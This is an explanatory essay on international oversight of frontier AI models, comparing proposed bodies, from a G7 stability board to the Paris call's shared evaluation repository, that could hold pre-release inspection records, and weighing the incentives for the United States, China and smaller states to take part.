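Canada wants a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. The idea comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 group of large economies set up in 2009 to monitor risks to the global financial system. The FSB's members include the United States and China, but its recommendations do not bind them. When reporters asked Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 3 December whether the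 AI board would definitely go ahead, he said only that Canada was working with its allies, Global News reported.

The scientists' October letter proposes a registry, but only of serious security incidents. It would not include inspectors' findings at companies with no such incidents yet. The body running the registry would set standards for containing AI systems. According to CNA, the scientists also want developers to keep frontier models off external networks at first.

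In July, Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, proposed an American standards body modelled on Finra, the private organisation that regulates US stockbrokers under government oversight. Developers would fund it, and independent experts would hold most of the seats on its board, according to the news site TechCentral. At first, companies would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release. Later, models would have to pass its tests to enter the US market. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models. The standards body would collect results for every frontier model in the world's most important market, but foreign governments would have no seat on its board.

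China has called for a global AI organisation open to all countries instead of one led by the United States, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*. China had already proposed a global AI organisation, with headquarters in Shanghai, in July 2025. Open membership would not by itself give the organisation a right to inspect any developer.

The Paris call of 9 November contains the most specific promise about records. Its signatories agree to "publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format" and to create a public shared repository, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The repository could hold test methods, tools, risk assessments and results. The signatories do not say in this passage who would run it or decide which findings are sensitive, though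 they give the network of national AI institutes a role in making results comparable.

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the official Canadian version leaves out that one word. The difference may be a slip, but verification is the part that would require inspectors. The call sets no sanctions or binding deadlines (Diario Huarpe, *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global*).

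The Paris call also has narrower support than the September statement. Five of the six governments that signed it had already signed the September statement. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, but his government did not sign, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Of the six companies in the voluntary White House accord on AI safety, only Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the Paris call.

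### Five possible homes for the database

The database's operator needs a legal right to inspect, or partners who have one. It also needs immunity for its archive, staff who understand frontier models, and enough trust from the United States and China that both will supply records.

| Possible home | Legal power to inspect | Immunity | Technical staff | Trust from the United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
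| New treaty body | Whatever the treaty grants | Whatever the treaty grants | None at first | Possible if both help to draft the treaty |
| Existing international organisation | None over AI developers without a new agreement | Usually strong | Few AI testers, but some experience with secrets | Both belong to the UN and the IAEA; China is not in the OECD |
| Network of national AI institutes | Only what each country's law or developers allow | None of its own | The best of the five | The United States belongs, China does not |
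| Club of allies | Members can make inspection a condition of market access | Depends on the agreement | Good, if Britain or the United States takes part | Little from China |
| Private clearinghouse | Contracts, unless a law compels developers to use it | None | Good, if it can match company salaries | Little from China if Washington oversees it |

A treaty body could have the strongest powers, but it would take the longest to create. Belfield notes that the nuclear regime took decades and expects that new AI institutions may also take years or decades. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, criticised the September statement on the grounds that companies could carry on undisturbed during years of negotiation, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already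 have, including those against computer intrusion, with the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions. Enforcement could work faster against a company that has broken the law, but it would not give a country such as Kenya the results of inspections in California.

An existing organisation could start sooner than a new one, at least as a place to store records. The UN has the widest membership, and in July 2026 all its members gathered for their first meeting dedicated to AI governance, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). But *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) found that the UN, the OECD and the national institutes were all considering how to contribute to a shared understanding of AI, and concluded that no single institution could lead that work.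 The scientific reports it discussed can overlap without much harm, but two databases that gave different conclusions about Corvane 4 would be a bigger problem.

Financial regulators have separated data collection from data storage. National supervisors gather confidential figures on what the largest banks owe one another and send them to a hub at the Bank for International Settlements, a Swiss-based organisation whose archives have immunity. The hub does not inspect banks. An AI board without a treaty could get similar protection by having national institutes carry out inspections and an established organisation store the results, though the institutes' own copies would remain unprotected.

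The network of institutes is the obvious source of inspectors because its members already test frontier models. But most of its access comes from agreements that are easy to end. For example, the memoranda in which OpenAI and Anthropic first promised the American institute access to their models, in August 2024, had no legal force (Jackson 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

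The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse in which the US government would oversee private auditors. The clearinghouse would accredit the auditors, pay for audits with fees from companies that choose to join, and assign an auditor to each audit so that a developer could not pick a friendly one. Other countries could copy the assignment rule even if they rejected the rest. They might well do so, because the Federation warns of growing partisan influence over federal agencies, and a foreign government has even less protection against that influence than an American company.

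### The US block on Britain's institute

Britain's AI Security Institute had money, experienced testers and developers willing to cooperate, but it still lost access to some American models in 2026 because the US government intervened.

In 2024 Anthropic worked with the British institute to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and the American institute planned to involve its British counterpart when it gave developers feedback. But after the Trump administration told developers to withhold new models from the British institute, Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. NDTV Profit reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation.

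The companies had good reason to treat the intervention as more than the request described in The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. In June, the US commerce secretary had put two Anthropic models under export controls within days of their launch. Anthropic had to disable both worldwide overnight and restored access only two weeks later. With that precedent in mind, a developer will probably comply with the next request too.

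The administration lifted the block in October after Britain's AI minister lobbied for it. He said a summit with King Charles III helped open the conversations, and few countries could repeat that. Britain also wants to be an "honest broker" and to make common AI standards the main subject of its G20 presidency. The G20 is a sensible place to try because it includes both the United States and China. But Britain would find it hard to convince Beijing that it is neutral while it needs Washington's permission to test American models.

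A database could make such a block visible even if it could not prevent it. Each record should show whether the developer or its government refused access. Otherwise readers would blame Corvane for an order from Arden. The secretariat should also keep its own copies of records so that a government that withdrew could not remove old entries, though it could still stop new ones.

### Reasons to take part

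Market access is the most direct incentive to join. Hassabis proposes eventually closing the US market to models that have not passed inspection, and a government with a smaller market could join others to make a similar threat credible. Belfield instead proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which a country could import advanced AI chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for frontier AI. This would put strong pressure on a country that buys all its chips abroad, but it would give the United States, whose companies design most of them, no reason to accept inspections. China might also resist, because it already faces American export controls and is building its own chip industry.

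Developers could also face fewer inspections. Arden's institute sent six people for 12 days to inspect Corvane 4, a total of 72 person-days. If ten countries each did the same, they would need 720. If nine of them relied on Arden's record and each sent two people for three days to check it, the total would be 126. Corvane would answer most questions once instead of ten times. The nine countries would have to trust Arden's institute for this to save any work, so mutual recognition would have to come first.

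States might value the knowledge of what rivals are doing more than either of these. Suppose that Arden and a rival state have both agreed to limit their largest training runs. In invented units, Arden gains 3 if both keep the limit and loses 6 if it alone does; if neither does, it gains nothing. When p is the probability that the rival keeps the limit, Arden benefits from keeping it only if

3p − 6(1 − p) > 0, or p > 2/3

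With only satellite images and rumours to go on, Arden might be 50% sure that its rival is keeping to the limit, and abandon the limit itself. Reliable inspection records could make it 90% sure. That would persuade Arden to keep to the limit only if it prefers mutual restraint to gaining a lead while its rival holds back. If it would rather cheat, the agreement needs penalties as well. The records could also show that the rival was further ahead than Arden had thought, and Arden might then speed up.

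Smaller states have reason to join because they can't force foreign developers to admit their inspectors, and access to other inspectors' findings may be the best they can get. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that safeguards need international cooperation because AI's risks cross borders, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

### Reasons to refuse

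The United States would lose some freedom of action by joining, and it already sees most of what its own developers know. It would give foreign governments information about American companies and get less in return, unless China joined too. China could make the opposite complaint about a database that began with American rules and testers.

Developers worry that deep access will expose weaknesses or sensitive data, while researchers reply that they cannot audit a system properly without such access. Some developers reject controlled release altogether. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese company Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access to AI, and his company published its latest model for anyone to download. Nobody can withdraw a model released this way, so the threat of a ban has less effect after release.

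Because the model was released openly, any institute can download and test it without asking Zhipu or China. A database could therefore hold useful results on Chinese open models from its first day, whether or not China joined. Each entry would have to state clearly that the test was an evaluation rather than an inspection.

### Starting with public documents

Governments can begin before they agree on everything. Belfield's path to an international agency starts with the first evaluations of frontier models and continues through the network of institutes. Countries then develop safeguards together, monitor compliance, and finally try out inspections of data centres. A database could grow in similar stages, as illustrated below.

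| Stage | What it would hold about Corvane | Who must agree | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Public documents | System card, published test results, open-source reports | Almost nobody | Unreleased models, and anything Corvane or Arden's institute prefers to hide |
| 2. Shared test results | The scores of 12 and 3 before release, with test conditions | Corvane, Arden and the institutes that receive the results | The chips in the warehouse |
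| 3. Confidential inspection findings | The full record, including refusals and checks of chips | States, by treaty or by law | Whatever inspectors and informants fail to find |

The Paris call would cover the first stage, and its standard format could last longest because later stages could use the same fields. The main danger is selective publication. Suppose institutes test 20 models and 5 fail. If they publish all 15 passes but withhold four of the failures as sensitive, readers see 1 failure in 16, or 6%, when the true rate is 25%. The institutes could prevent this without revealing any secrets by publishing how many tests they ran and how many results they withheld.

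The second stage has partly existed since the American and British institutes began working together in 2024, but the block showed how quickly that cooperation can stop. This stage needs written confidentiality commitments and a procedure for explaining different results. Handling perhaps ten models in a row without a serious leak would be a fair test of both. A few institutes could do this without waiting for the rest of the network.

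The third stage is a much larger step, because the first two give no one the right to enter a data centre, however many exchanges of test results succeed. Governments could also stop before the third stage and claim to have solved the problem. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, warns that a process limited to the companies would give governments "cover to appear to be doing something". He adds that international standards bodies in finance worked because countries that ignored them faced real consequences.

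The agreement for the second stage should therefore set a date by which members must vote on inspection rights, and require each member's vote to be published. Members could still vote no, but the staged start would already have produced usable records, which a failed treaty conference would not.

### Whether a club would harden blocs

A database limited to allies might make an agreement with China less likely. If the United States and its partners collected evidence on one another and used it to decide who got chips or models, Beijing could reasonably see the database as part of the export controls against it. China could then build a rival system with its own tests and members, and countries allied with neither side would have to choose which to join. The G7 has already discussed a scheme that would give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, partly to strengthen their defences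 against rivals like China, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

Supporters of a club can answer that the blocs already exist and that waiting for everyone to join means having no records in the meantime. They can also point to shipping, where fourteen European authorities signed the Paris agreement on port inspections in 1982 and Asian and Pacific countries, including China, signed their own in Tokyo in 1993. The United States belongs to neither and inspects ships under its own programme. All three supply results to the Equasis website, where a shipowner in Singapore can look up an inspection in Rotterdam, Shanghai or Houston.

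The shipping comparison is encouraging, but it makes an AI database look easier to achieve than it is. The three shipping systems enforce largely the same international safety conventions, while AI has no common conventions. A ship that trades worldwide also needs ports in all three regions, whereas a Chinese AI developer can do well without American customers.

The harm a club did would depend on its rules. If it denied chips to outsiders, as Belfield suggests, the objection would be hard to answer. If it published its entry conditions, admitted any state that met them and let everyone read its public records, China would have less reason to build a separate system. Members could also keep talking to China. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, met President Xi Jinping on 17 November and proposed monitoring methods and shared lessons from AI incidents, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls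 for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026). The Canadian account of the meeting mentions closer cooperation but no mechanism or timetable. The two sides could start by exchanging only lists of fingerprints, which would show each side which released models the other had tested.
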